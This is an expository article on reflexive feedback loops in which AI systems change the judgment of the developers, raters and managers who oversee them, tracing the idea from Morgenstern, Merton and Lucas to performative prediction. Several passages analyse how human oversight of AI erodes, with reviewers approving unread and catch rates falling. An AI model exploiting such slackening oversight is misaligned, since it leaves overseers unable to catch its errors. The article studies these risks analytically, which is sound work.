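# Reflexive feedback between AI systems and the people who direct them

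## Fixed environments and the people who direct AI

In reflexive feedback between AI systems and people, a system's decisions change the judgment of its decision-makers (the people or groups who build, instruct, approve or correct it), and their changed judgment then alters what the system does or how they train it. For instance, a manager who has approved a few hundred sound recommendations from a program may start approving them unread, leaving the program with less oversight than anyone planned. Economists and sociologists have studied similar loops since the 1920s. They matter for AI because engineers usually assume that the people around a system will stay the same when they predict what it will do and plan how to control it.

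That habit has a source in the mathematics of machine learning, which in its usual form has no place for people who change.

### The usual setup for prediction and planning

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Take a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default. Each example pairs some features x (income, debts, repayment history) with a label y (defaulted or not). The bank's engineers assume that every such pair z = (x, y), past or future, comes from one probability distribution D. They choose a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on each mistake, and search for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss:

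Risk(θ, D) = the average of ℓ(θ; z) over pairs z drawn from D

The parameters θ appear only in the loss, not in the data distribution D, which means that borrowers behave the same whichever model the bank uses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this as an assumption of an immutable data-generating process.

The assumption is convenient because, if D never changes, the engineers can hold back some old loans, test the model on them, and use the error to estimate next year's error. They can also compare fifty candidate models on the same data without making a new loan.

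But the assumption can fail in lending. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) explains that a lender may charge more to people whom its model marks as likely to default, and that the higher interest makes default more likely. As an invented example, suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 borrowers, and at the standard rate 40 of the 200 would default, along with 60 of the other 800. The bank charges the flagged group more, and 60 of them default instead of 40. An engineer who checks the records finds a default rate of 30% among the flagged borrowers and 7.5% among the rest. The model seems to separate good borrowers from bad even better than it did on the old data (20% against 7.5%), but the bank's higher interest caused the 20 extra defaults.

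The error can also occur in the opposite direction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions the case of a doctor who predicts illness in order to prevent it. If the doctor's warning works, it will look like a false alarm in the records.

Planning has its own standard model. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error what to do over many steps, and researchers usually describe its situation as a Markov decision process. This has four parts:

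- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions a;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), a number for how good it is to take action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the transition rule depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Researchers usually multiply each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step it is delayed.

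It is easy to misread what stays fixed here. The agent's actions do change the world; a robot that moves a box has changed the state. The *rule* is what stays put. P and R are the same functions whichever policy the agent follows, and the standard method for finding the best policy depends on this. That method rests on the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

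where the sum Σ runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. A computer can solve this by starting from guesses and correcting them until they agree with each other. Now suppose that adopting the resulting policy changed P. The computer would have found the best policy for a world that disappeared when someone switched the policy on.

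Both setups make the fixed-environment assumption that the rules by which the world and the people in it respond do not depend on which AI system someone deploys.

Some environments are unaffected by predictions about them or by the choice of AI system. The sociologist Robert Merton gave an example from astronomy in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948): "Predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit." Board games are nearly as fixed, since the rules and the value of a win stay the same however strong the program is, though a human opponent who studies the program's old games may play differently. The division between fixed and changeable environments does not quite match the division between nature and society. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather.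 Whether an environment can be treated as fixed depends on whether the forecast or the choice of AI system affects it through some chain of causes, and how strongly.

### The people outside the model

For AI systems the chain often runs through the people in charge, and the standard setups either omit these people or freeze them.

Developers choose the loss function, the reward and the training data, and decide when to retrain, but they do not appear in the equations. Raters, the people who grade or compare an AI system's outputs, become part of the reward function R. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, engineers fit R to the raters' judgments and then train the chatbot to score well on it, so R reflects the standards the raters held when the engineers collected the grades. Managers who approve AI output belong in P, since a proposal takes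 effect only with some probability. Users who write instructions supply the inputs, so their habits form part of the distribution D.

Here is the manager example in more detail, again with invented numbers. An AI system proposes purchases. A cautious proposal is always approved and earns 6. A bold one earns 10, but only if the manager approves it. The engineers see from past records that the manager approves 70% of bold proposals, and calculate that these earn 7 on average. So the system starts making bold proposals. If a few of the purchases go badly, the manager becomes wary and approvals drop to 50%. Bold proposals then earn 5 on average, less than cautious ones. If the purchases go well, the manager stops reading the proposals and approvals rise to 95%. Earnings go up, but the company has lost most of the check it thought it had. The 70% figure was accurate, but it came from decisions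 the manager made before working with this system.

If the state includes the manager's trust, and the model specifies how that trust rises and falls, the enlarged process again has a fixed transition rule. The fixed-environment assumption is therefore partly a choice about what to include in the model. Enlarging the state is difficult, though, because someone has to find out how trust actually changes, and an engineer cannot read trust off a log. Raters pose a more fundamental problem, because a change in the rater changes the reward, and so changes what counts as doing well. A developer may respond by rewriting the learning program itself, and it is hard to see how anyone would list every possible rewrite in advance as a set of states.

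When the people who direct an AI system also measure its performance, their expectations can affect the measurement. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical study, separates two ways in which a prediction can bring about its own success. Suppose a teacher hears that a pupil will do well. The teacher may set harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more and earns a high mark, or may teach the same lessons and grade the pupil's essay more kindly. The mark is high either way, but only the harder exercises improve the pupil's work. The study also discusses the crime-prediction software that police in many American cities have used since 2011. Extra patrols go to the predicted area and record more crime there, whether or not more crime takes place. Similarly, a rater who has come to expect good answers from a chatbot may grade them more kindly, so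 a rising score would not by itself show that the answers had improved.

In all of these examples, an AI system changes the humans who direct it. The situation is different when an agent changes itself or must predict itself. For example, a smoker might never try to quit because she expects to fail. The same person makes both the forecast and the choice. An AI agent would face a similar situation if its model of the world had to include its own future decisions. Researchers call an agent that is part of the world it reasons about an embedded agent.

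How far managers and raters change, and in which direction, is mostly an empirical question, and an outside observer could in principle watch both the people and the program. An agent predicting itself cannot observe from outside, and part of its difficulty is logical because its prediction is one of the things it has to predict. The two situations can occur together, as when developers will retrain a system in response to what it does. To foresee the results of its actions, that system would have to predict both the developers and its own later self.

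### Reflexivity before machine learning

Reflexivity is the idea that beliefs about a situation can alter the situation. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, gave one of the earliest careful statements of it. Morgenstern spent time at Harvard in the 1920s, when the Harvard Economic Service was publishing forecasts based on three curves labelled A, B and C. In a 1928 book he attacked the whole practice of economic forecasting. According to *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), a history of American forecasters, Morgenstern thought the economy too complex to show the regular patterns that the curves required. He also objected that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure," a problem that better data could not solve.

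Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at a station on the way. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern added that the problem gets worse with more than two people, as in any real economy.

He had found a real problem and, I think it is fair to put it this way, overstated it.

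A forecast can influence events and still be correct. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will remain true after it is announced if the outcome varies continuously with the announcement. Morgenstern's later description was a little softer than his original attack. MacTutor's online biography *Oskar Morgenstern* quotes him on the "virtual impossibilities of prediction" that the book had examined.

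In a 1948 article, Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads to new behaviour, which makes the belief true. The article opens with a fictional bank in 1932 that is sound and well run. Its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed. Merton noted that a prophecy can also prevent its own fulfilment, but he set such cases aside.

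The bank was a parable, and the article's main subject was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion shut thousands of Black workers out of many jobs and left them little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists took this as proof that they had been right. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions had admitted Black workers. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because those industries may have differed in other ways.

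Biggs (2011) later tightened the definition in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. A person acts on a belief about another person or an institution, and the action makes the belief true, whereas a different belief would have led to a different outcome. At least some of those involved must also wrongly think that the belief merely reflected the facts. This rules out conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where every driver knows that the custom holds only because everyone follows it. The definition also casts some doubt on part of Merton's account of prejudice. If white Americans denied Black children a decent education out of hatred or fear, and the belief in inferior ability was an excuse, then correcting the belief would have changed little.

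In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper used a broader term, the "Oedipus effect", for the influence of a prediction on the event predicted. The name comes from the Greek legend in which a king hears that his son will kill him and abandons the child, who grows up not knowing his father and kills him in a quarrel. Popper believed for a time that the effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural sciences, but he changed his mind after deciding that expectations play a similar part in biology.

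Popper's student George Soros applied the idea to finance. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, distinguishes two uses of thinking. People try to understand the world, so that the facts shape their beliefs, and they try to change it to suit themselves, so that their beliefs shape the facts. When they do both at once, beliefs and facts keep changing each other, and neither can serve as a fixed reference for the other. For example, investors who believe that markets are efficient will invest differently, which changes the market they were trying to understand. Soros says this view helped him anticipate the financial crisis of 2008, though the essay offers little evidence beyond his own word, and he concedes that nobody has analysed such loops rigorously. Still, his picture is closer to the AI case than Morgenstern's is. Morgenstern worried about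 a forecaster who disturbs an economy by publishing a forecast, whereas Soros described participants who keep revising their views as events respond to them, much as a developer keeps revising a system after seeing what it does.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that machine learning theory excluded feedback between model and data until recently, even though economists had been debating the problem for decades. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues made this feedback explicit by replacing the fixed distribution D with D(θ), a distribution that depends on the model in use. The formula mainly covers the people the model makes predictions about, such as borrowers and patients. It still mostly leaves out the developers, raters and managers who decide what the model should be.

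## What reflexive feedback is and the argument built on it

To bring developers, raters and managers back into the picture, let h stand for a decision-maker's judgment at some moment: how far they trust the system, how closely they check it, what they count as a good answer. Let a stand for how the AI system behaves. Reflexive feedback then needs two rules:

h(next) = g(h, a)

a(next) = f(a, h(next))

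The rule g covers the system's effect on the decision-maker, and f covers the decision-maker's effect on the system, whether through instructions, approvals or retraining. A feedback loop requires both effects. If a novelist picks up a few turns of phrase from a chatbot, but that change never reaches the chatbot or its developers, there is no loop.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a loop of this kind involving AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little supervision. An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission to continue, and the user eventually stops reading the requests closely before approving them. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so these careless approvals can enter the next round of training as if they were careful ones. The paper bases its argument on studies of the separate steps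 and describes the complete loop as potential.

### What makes a system reflexive

Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, tried to make Soros's idea precise. On this account a reflexive system needs:

- an environment;
- at least one agent acting in it;
- a goal that the agent pursues;
- a "cognitive function", some way for the agent to learn the state of the environment and compare it with the goal;
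- a "manipulative function", some way for the agent to change the environment;
- an internal model connecting the two functions, which maps states of the environment to possible actions and their consequences.

A room thermostat meets all six conditions. It has a target temperature, a thermometer, a switch for the heating, and a rule that links the reading to the switch. To avoid calling a thermostat reflexive, Beinhocker adds two requirements. The agent's internal model must be able to change in response to what happens. The system must also be complex, with different agents that interact and nonlinear feedback, in which effects are out of proportion to their causes.

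Nonlinearity alone can make a simple device hard to predict. Beinhocker imagines a thermostat that resets itself from T to cT − cT², where c is a constant and T is on a scale from 0 to 1. With c = 2, the setting settles at 0.5. With c = 3.2, it eventually alternates between two values, and with c = 3.9, it varies without repeating.

For the people who oversee AI, though, updating matters more than complexity. An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do from its rule, but predicting what a reviewer will do next year also requires knowing how the reviewer's rule will change. The rule may change in kind, as when a reviewer who used to check every claim starts checking only that the answer has citations. One reviewer and one program can form such a loop without much complexity. Beinhocker's text allows this, since it describes a bacterium swimming towards sugar as a reflexive system with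 a single agent, which is hard to reconcile with a strict requirement for many agents.

### Effects that look similar

Several other effects can look just like reflexive feedback in a company's records, and they call for different repairs.

The simplest case is outside drift. Suppose a reviewer starts rejecting more of an AI system's work because a regulator has issued stricter rules. A forecast based on the old rejection rate will fail, but the system did not cause the change. To tell whether a system caused a change, we need to know whether the reviewer would have changed without it, or with another system in its place. This is usually impossible to determine from the records of one office with one system.

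An ordinary control loop can also be mistaken for a reflexive one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models human oversight as a loop in which people keep adjusting a system's course in response to feedback about its effects. For example, a radiologist might override a diagnostic program whenever its reading falls below a certain standard. Worse readings lead to more overrides, much as a colder room makes a thermostat supply more heat, and an engineer who knows the standard can predict the overrides. The feedback becomes reflexive when the program's record changes the standard itself, so that after a year the radiologist overrides only glaring mistakes.

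Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites work by Gao and colleagues in which harder optimisation of a proxy for the true goal at first improved performance on that goal and then reduced it. The goal didn't change, but the proxy stopped tracking it. Großmann uses "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI system changes the preferences and values by which people judge it, so the goal itself changes. Target shift is a form of reflexive feedback if the changed values go on to affect the system, whereas Goodhart's law needs no such loop.

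The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made an objection to economic forecasting that economists now call the Lucas critique. An equation that fits people's behaviour under one policy may not fit under another, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do. One of the examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by treating every tax change as permanent. But governments bring in these credits to fight recessions and later withdraw them, so firms have a reason to buy while the credit lasts. Lucas worked out how far this would throw off the estimate:

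true effect ÷ forecast effect = [1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] ÷ (r + δ)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, q is the chance that an absent credit appears next year, and p is the chance that an existing one survives. If r = 0.14, δ = 0.15, and a credit is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year (q = 0.2, p = 0), the ratio is 1.31 ÷ 0.29, or about 4.5. Lucas expected a somewhat smaller figure if firms needed longer to adjust, but still thought the true effect might be several times the estimate. In this example firms respond to the government, but the equations leave out the government's own judgment. With reflexive feedback, the firms' responses would also affect that judgment.

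Job applicants who learn that a program screens résumés may rewrite theirs to suit it. This is strategic gaming and not yet reflexive feedback, because the applicants do it on purpose and do not direct the program. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) add in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that recruiters may then recalibrate their own criteria. If the recruiters also adjust the program to match, the gaming has started a reflexive loop.

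### The argument in four premises

Suppose that a developer or a company has forecast how an AI system will perform, or how well people will control it. The argument against relying on that forecast runs as follows:

1. The forecast held the decision-maker's behaviour fixed.
2. The AI system's decisions change that behaviour.
3. The change matters to the quantity in the forecast.
4. The forecaster could not have modelled the change well enough beforehand.

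Therefore the forecast is not warranted for the system as people actually use it.

"Not warranted" is weaker than "false". The forecast may still come true by luck, or because two errors cancel. If premise 4 fails while the others hold, the forecaster has made a mistake but can correct it. Lucas called such forecasts "correctibly incorrect".

Premise 1 is true of much current practice. Trivedi and colleagues describe how developers train language models on fixed collections of text, tune them against a frozen reward model, and measure progress on fixed tests. Even a simulation of how people respond can leave out the decision-maker. In *Economic World Model* (2026), neural networks learn how different households react to economic conditions and policy, but the government's actions follow the historical record.

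A forecaster can partly escape the premise by re-estimating often. Lucas observed that professional forecasters already adjusted their equations whenever recent forecasts had all missed in the same direction. This worked well for forecasting the next few quarters but was nearly useless for judging long-run policy. Suppose the share of errors a reviewer catches drifts at random, typically by 2 percentage points a month. Random drift grows with the square root of time, so the typical drift is about 7 points after one year and 14 after four. Monthly updates keep next month's forecast accurate, but they do little for a decision today that depends on the share of errors the reviewer will catch four years from now.

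Premise 2 is a causal claim. Experiments on people who take AI advice bear on it directly, but the answer will depend on the job and on what the company is changing. If the company replaces one drafting assistant with a slightly better one, its records already include the effect of working with an assistant, and the reviewer's habits may hardly change. If it replaces the assistant with an agent that sends the letters itself, the old records describe a different job. *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about schools. Relationships between effort and results that researchers estimated before digital teaching may not hold after it, even if the old models still fit the data well. The paper concludes that inference becomes conditional on the teaching regime, not that it becomes impossible.

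### How much the change matters

A decision-maker may change without doing much damage to a forecast. For small changes, the error is roughly

(how strongly the forecast quantity depends on the decision-maker's behaviour) × (how much that behaviour changes)

and if either factor is close to zero, so is the error.

Take an invented case. An AI assistant carries out 1,000 tasks and makes an error in 10% of them, which is 100 errors. A reviewer catches 80% of these, so 20 slip through. The number that slips through is

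tasks × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

and at this error rate each percentage point off the catch rate lets one more error through. A fall from 80% to 78% would raise the total from 20 to 22, which few companies would notice. But suppose the assistant's good record makes the reviewer more trusting, and the catch rate falls to 50%. Now 50 errors slip through.

The developers then improve the assistant and halve its error rate. It now makes 50 errors, the reviewer misses half of them, and 25 get through, which is still more than at the start. The reviewer would have to catch 60% of the errors to bring that number back to its starting level. If the assistant erred in fewer than 2% of tasks, fewer than 20 errors would get through even if the reviewer caught none, so a good enough assistant removes the problem by this count. But the count treats all errors as equally serious, and the last few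 might be the worst.

So far only the reviewer has changed. Suppose the developers now train the next version of the assistant on the answers the reviewer approves, and that the reviewer never rejects correct work. At the original error rate and an 80% catch rate, the reviewer approves 920 answers, of which 20 (2.2%) are wrong. At a 50% catch rate, the reviewer approves 950, of which 50 (5.3%) are wrong. The share of wrong answers in the training data has more than doubled, and if the next version learns from them, the reviewer's trust has changed the assistant.

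Whether effects like this are large enough to matter has to be tested, and economists have done so for the Lucas critique. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which the critique held by design, because people looked ahead and the central bank switched from one interest-rate rule to another halfway through each run. The switches copied ones that economists had estimated for the US Federal Reserve. Rudebusch then fitted equations that did not explicitly include expectations and applied a standard test for whether they changed at the midpoint. The test, set to give a false alarm 5% of the time, detected a break in about 6% of runs in the typical case and no more than 16% in any case. The equations had barely changed. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to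 45%.

This is good evidence that a true objection can make little practical difference, but it covers only moderate changes. Rudebusch warned that equations that survived past policy shifts might not suit shifts outside historical experience, and noted that Jesper Lindé had found significant breaks using a different simulated economy. Replacing an assistant with an autonomous agent may well be a shift outside historical experience.

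The economists' reassurance also may not fully carry over to AI. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that small changes in policy are safe to analyse with old data, because the public would take a long time to learn that policy had changed. That reasoning fits people who adjust their plans when they notice something new, but a reviewer's attention can fade without the reviewer noticing anything new.

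### Adding the people to the model

The natural reply to this argument is to model the decision-makers too, for instance by adding the purchasing manager's trust to the state. On this view, prediction is harder when people adapt, but it is still the same kind of problem.

Trivedi and colleagues reject this answer. Their term for the underlying problem is *endogenous non-stationarity*: putting a policy π to use changes the transition rule P or the reward R, because other agents adapt to it. In symbols,

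P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a) or R_π(s, a) ≠ R(s, a)

where the subscript marks the rules that hold once π is in use. They then define the *train-test-deploy gap* as the difference between the performance that historical data lead developers to expect and the performance in use:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. For the bold proposals in the purchasing example, the gap is 7 − 5 = 2 if the manager becomes wary, and 7 − 9.5 = −2.5 if the manager stops reading them.

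The negative gap shows that one of the paper's stronger claims has a limit. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a system which exploits past patterns aggressively can be "self-undermining": further training raises its expected performance but lowers its real performance. They split the effect of further training on real performance into a direct gain, with everyone else's behaviour fixed, and an indirect effect through other people's responses. If the responses hurt the system and are strong enough, the indirect loss exceeds the direct gain. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the responses are harmful to the system. That assumption fits a manager who becomes wary or a competitor who learns to exploit the system. A manager who becomes too trusting instead improves the system's score, so developers who watch only the score will see no sign of trouble.

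Against the proposal to model everyone, Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons for doubt.

One argument is that nobody has data on how people behave around a capable system that is new and used at an untried scale. Past behaviour offers some guidance about individuals, but not about the effects of the new system's own influence. This argument seems right on the day of release but weakens afterwards, because a company that starts with 50 users can learn from them before it adds 50,000. A small trial will still miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses the system.

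Another is reflexivity in Soros's sense. When people know that a system is predicting them, they respond partly to the prediction. A model of their response then has to include their model of the system, and so on, until the modeller ends the series by again treating someone's behaviour as fixed. Trivedi and colleagues point to financial markets, where decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, and to epidemics, where people who hear a forecast change their behaviour and so alter the spread of the disease. But Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a forecast can be correct even when people respond to it. This kind of reflexivity also doesn't describe a tired reviewer who clicks "approve" without trying to outguess anyone.

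The last reason is the number of parties. People hold different beliefs and goals, institutions follow complicated procedures, and other companies' programs also adapt. There are soon too many possible combinations to compute, so modellers usually treat the other parties as part of a fixed environment, which brings back the assumption they were trying to remove. This reason is strong for a pricing program in a national market and much weaker for one assistant with one reviewer. Trivedi and colleagues allow that for weakly capable systems the gap may stay within bounds.

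Trivedi and colleagues separately argue that even a system that could foresee every response could not replace participation, because people affected by an important decision need a way to contest it, demand reasons, and contribute what only they know. A landlord's program might predict a tenant's objections to an eviction perfectly, and the tenant would still not have had a hearing. A larger model also leaves open whose values should count once an AI system can change them. This argument is about what makes a decision legitimate, so it gives little support to premise 4, which concerns accuracy, although a hearing can bring out facts that the model lacked.

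Economists, meanwhile, have gone ahead and modelled people who respond. Lucas ended by proposing a way to do it:

x = G(y, λ, noise)

y(next) = F(y, x, θ(λ), noise)

Here y describes the economy, x is what the government does, λ is the policy rule it follows, and θ is how people behave. The old method treated θ as a constant. Lucas asked economists to estimate θ(λ), which is how behaviour varies with the rule. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* soon applied a related method, letting people's expectations respond to policy in two existing models of the US economy. A company could do something similar by giving reviewers assistants with different error rates and recording how the catch rate varies.

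Under Lucas's method, forecasters can hope to predict people's responses only if those people understand the rule they are responding to. Policy makers who want good forecasts therefore "must take [citizens] into their confidence". Lucas thought that perhaps no conceivable model could forecast responses to sudden or unexplained policy changes. A developer who changes an assistant every few weeks without telling the reviewers is in much the same position as a government that improvises its tax policy.

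According to *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026), a model that has learned people's preferences and the available technology can predict behaviour under a new policy, whereas a black-box model fitted only to past outcomes predicts it wrongly. This result depends on preferences and technology staying the same when the policy changes. That assumption may be reasonable for a change in interest rates, but it is much less safe when an AI system can alter what its raters count as a good answer, because that changes their preferences. Even in economics, Rudebusch notes, some of the models built to answer Lucas's critique failed tests of stability.

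Most of this work also leaves the policy maker outside the model. The economist Herschel Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reported that Lucas's critique also applies to his own remedy, and proposed modelling the policy maker's choices as well. *ADAGE* (2025) builds simulations in which people adapt to a policy while the policy adapts to them, and says that the policy's adaptation to people has received "comparatively little attention". That adaptation matters most for AI, because the person who responds to the system may also decide how to change it.

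Control engineers have long worked with a simpler kind of feedback. The designers of a car's cruise control, for instance, model how the car responds to the throttle. *Keeping an Eye on AI* applies this approach to people, with one loop for the person using the system and another around it for the overseer, who can report problems to the developers. Such a diagram helps show where a correction should come from, but someone would still have to measure how quickly an overseer's standards will slip.

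Premise 4 therefore holds in some cases and fails in others, and the forecaster will often know the direction of a change but not its size. Beinhocker distinguishes forecasting a future state from predicting what follows from a theory. Biologists cannot forecast how a species will evolve, but Darwin's theory implied that rocks older than the Cambrian period should contain fossils, and researchers found them about a century later. Similarly, a company may have good reason to expect that a long run of correct answers will make its reviewer less careful, but no good reason to expect any particular catch rate. If it knows only that the rate will stay between 50% and 80%, it should plan for 20 to 50 missed errors per 1,000 tasks at the original error rate.

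## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose the company tells its reviewers what catch rate it expects from them. A forecast of 50% might hurt their pride, so that they check more carefully and catch 70% of the errors. A forecast of 80% might reassure them, so that they catch only 60%. Both forecasts are wrong because the company announced them. But if the catch rate falls in a straight line between these two points, a forecast of 65% will come true even though the reviewers react to it.

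In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, worked out when such a forecast exists. Grunberg and Modigliani called a forecast private if the people concerned never hear it and public if they do. Morgenstern's objection applied only to public forecasts.

### Forecasts that survive their announcement

A response function R gives the outcome R(p) that follows from announcing the forecast p. Both are between 0 and 1, like shares and probabilities. A public forecast is true when p = R(p). The 1954 result is that at least one such p exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

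To prove this, let g(p) = R(p) − p, the gap between outcome and forecast. If the forecaster announces 0, the outcome cannot be below 0, so g(0) is zero or positive. If the forecaster announces 1, the outcome cannot be above 1, so g(1) is zero or negative. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere, and at that point R(p) = p.

Simon made the same argument with a drawing, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce. It shows a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal if it stays within the square. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the argument uses a more general result called Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

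So a true forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. An obvious method is to announce a forecast, see what happens, announce that outcome as the next forecast, and repeat. Whether this works depends on how people react.

Take a club that forecasts what share of its members will come to the weekly dinner. Members like company, so a higher forecast brings more of them:

R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

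Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 0.6. If the club starts with a forecast of 0.2, the next ones are 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.575. Each error is half the size of the last, and the forecasts settle at 0.6.

Now take an app that forecasts what share of drivers leaving a stadium will use the main road. Drivers avoid the road if it sounds busy:

R(p) = 1.2 − 1.5p, cut off at 0 and 1

Here the true forecast is 0.48, but an app that starts at 0.5 and corrects itself every night will then forecast 0.45, 0.525, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.33. Each error is one and a half times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. By the tenth night the app forecasts that nobody will take the main road, so everybody does. The next night it forecasts that everybody will, so nobody does, and its forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1.

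The theorem holds here, since a forecast of 0.48 would have come true on any night. The app's developers just needed to adjust the forecast more gradually. If they had moved each forecast only halfway towards the latest outcome, the app would have announced 0.5, 0.475, 0.481 and 0.480.

The developers could also solve for 0.48 directly if they knew R. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out how much this asks of a forecaster, who must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the announcement. Suppose half the drivers ignore the app, and 60% of those take the main road anyway. Then R(p) = 0.9 − 0.75p near the true forecast, which moves from 0.48 to about 0.51. (Simple repeated correction now works, because the disbelievers dampen the reaction.)

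Palacio-Vera argues that the forecaster sometimes needs to know less than this, depending on how people respond to each other. The model has two main types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a traffic jam. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after being wrong. With enough hermits, the crowd settles at one level by itself, and a forecaster who could have been right in private can be right in public without knowing how many people believe the forecast. If nearly everyone is a tracker, the outcome is whatever people come to expect. A forecast that everyone believes can then come true even when no private forecast would have, so the forecaster's main problem is being believed.

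Publishing a bad forecast can also do harm that keeping it secret would not. Palacio-Vera recounts a 1964 model by the economist Rothschild, in which a public forecast influences the market for a farm commodity. If the forecasts are perfect and certain stability conditions hold, the price swings shrink until the price settles, but it never settles if the forecasts are imperfect and people at least partly believe them.

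### Reactions that defeat forecasts

Suppose a contrarian hears a forecast that she will go out tonight with probability p. She goes out if p is below one half and stays at home otherwise. R(p) is therefore 1 for forecasts below one half and 0 for the rest, so no p equals R(p). A friend who knows her well could write the right answer in a sealed envelope every night, but any answer the friend told her would be wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani knew of this case but thought it had little practical importance. They compared it to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show their coin first.

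Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes such cases more seriously. The paper sorts reactions that defeat a forecast into three kinds:

- **Weak:** the forecaster can predict the reaction, and people are not trying to prove the forecast wrong.
- **Strong:** the forecaster cannot predict the reaction, though people are still not trying to prove the forecast wrong.
- **Vicious:** people want to prove the forecast wrong.

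Weak reactions cause trouble only when R has a jump. Harel collects examples from earlier critics of the 1954 theorem. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can be 40% or 50% but never 43%. Newspapers round their polls, so voters react to 43% rather than 42.8752%. Shoppers may treat $39.99 and $40 as quite different prices. Henshel, one of these critics, suggested that the theorem might be valid but apply to no actual cases.

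I think this overstates the damage. Only a downward jump can take the graph of R from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, so upward jumps do no harm. The size of the jump also matters. If ten million voters change their minds one at a time as the forecast rises, some forecast will be within one vote of the result. A large miss requires many people to switch at the same threshold. In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg still held that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases of self-defeating public forecasts.

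*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) describes a less obvious failure. In its model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data, even when the economy was otherwise well behaved.

Harel's example of a strong reaction is an engineer who hears that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and invents a way to stop it. Nobody could have included the invention in the response function beforehand. Harel concludes that a true public forecast is always impossible in such cases, but it follows only that no method will reliably find one, since somebody might still guess right. Harel concedes that creative people can make private forecasts wrong too, but a public forecast adds a motive, since without the warning the engineer would probably have worked on something else.

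Harel suggests, as an example of a vicious reaction, that firms under price controls may deliberately produce less than an official has forecast, to make the official look incompetent and get the government to raise the price. This could happen, but a low price already gives firms a reason to produce less, and Harel admits that the manipulation would be hard to verify.

Harel also wants scientists to be able to detect these reactions in data. The proposed test compares a theory's forecasts from before people believed it with its forecasts afterwards, instead of asking what would have happened if nobody had heard them. This is practical, but it doesn't really avoid the what-if question. If a theory of wheat prices works one year and fails the next, the farmers may have reacted to it, or the weather may have changed. Harel's definition requires that the reaction caused the failure, which a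 before-and-after comparison cannot establish by itself.

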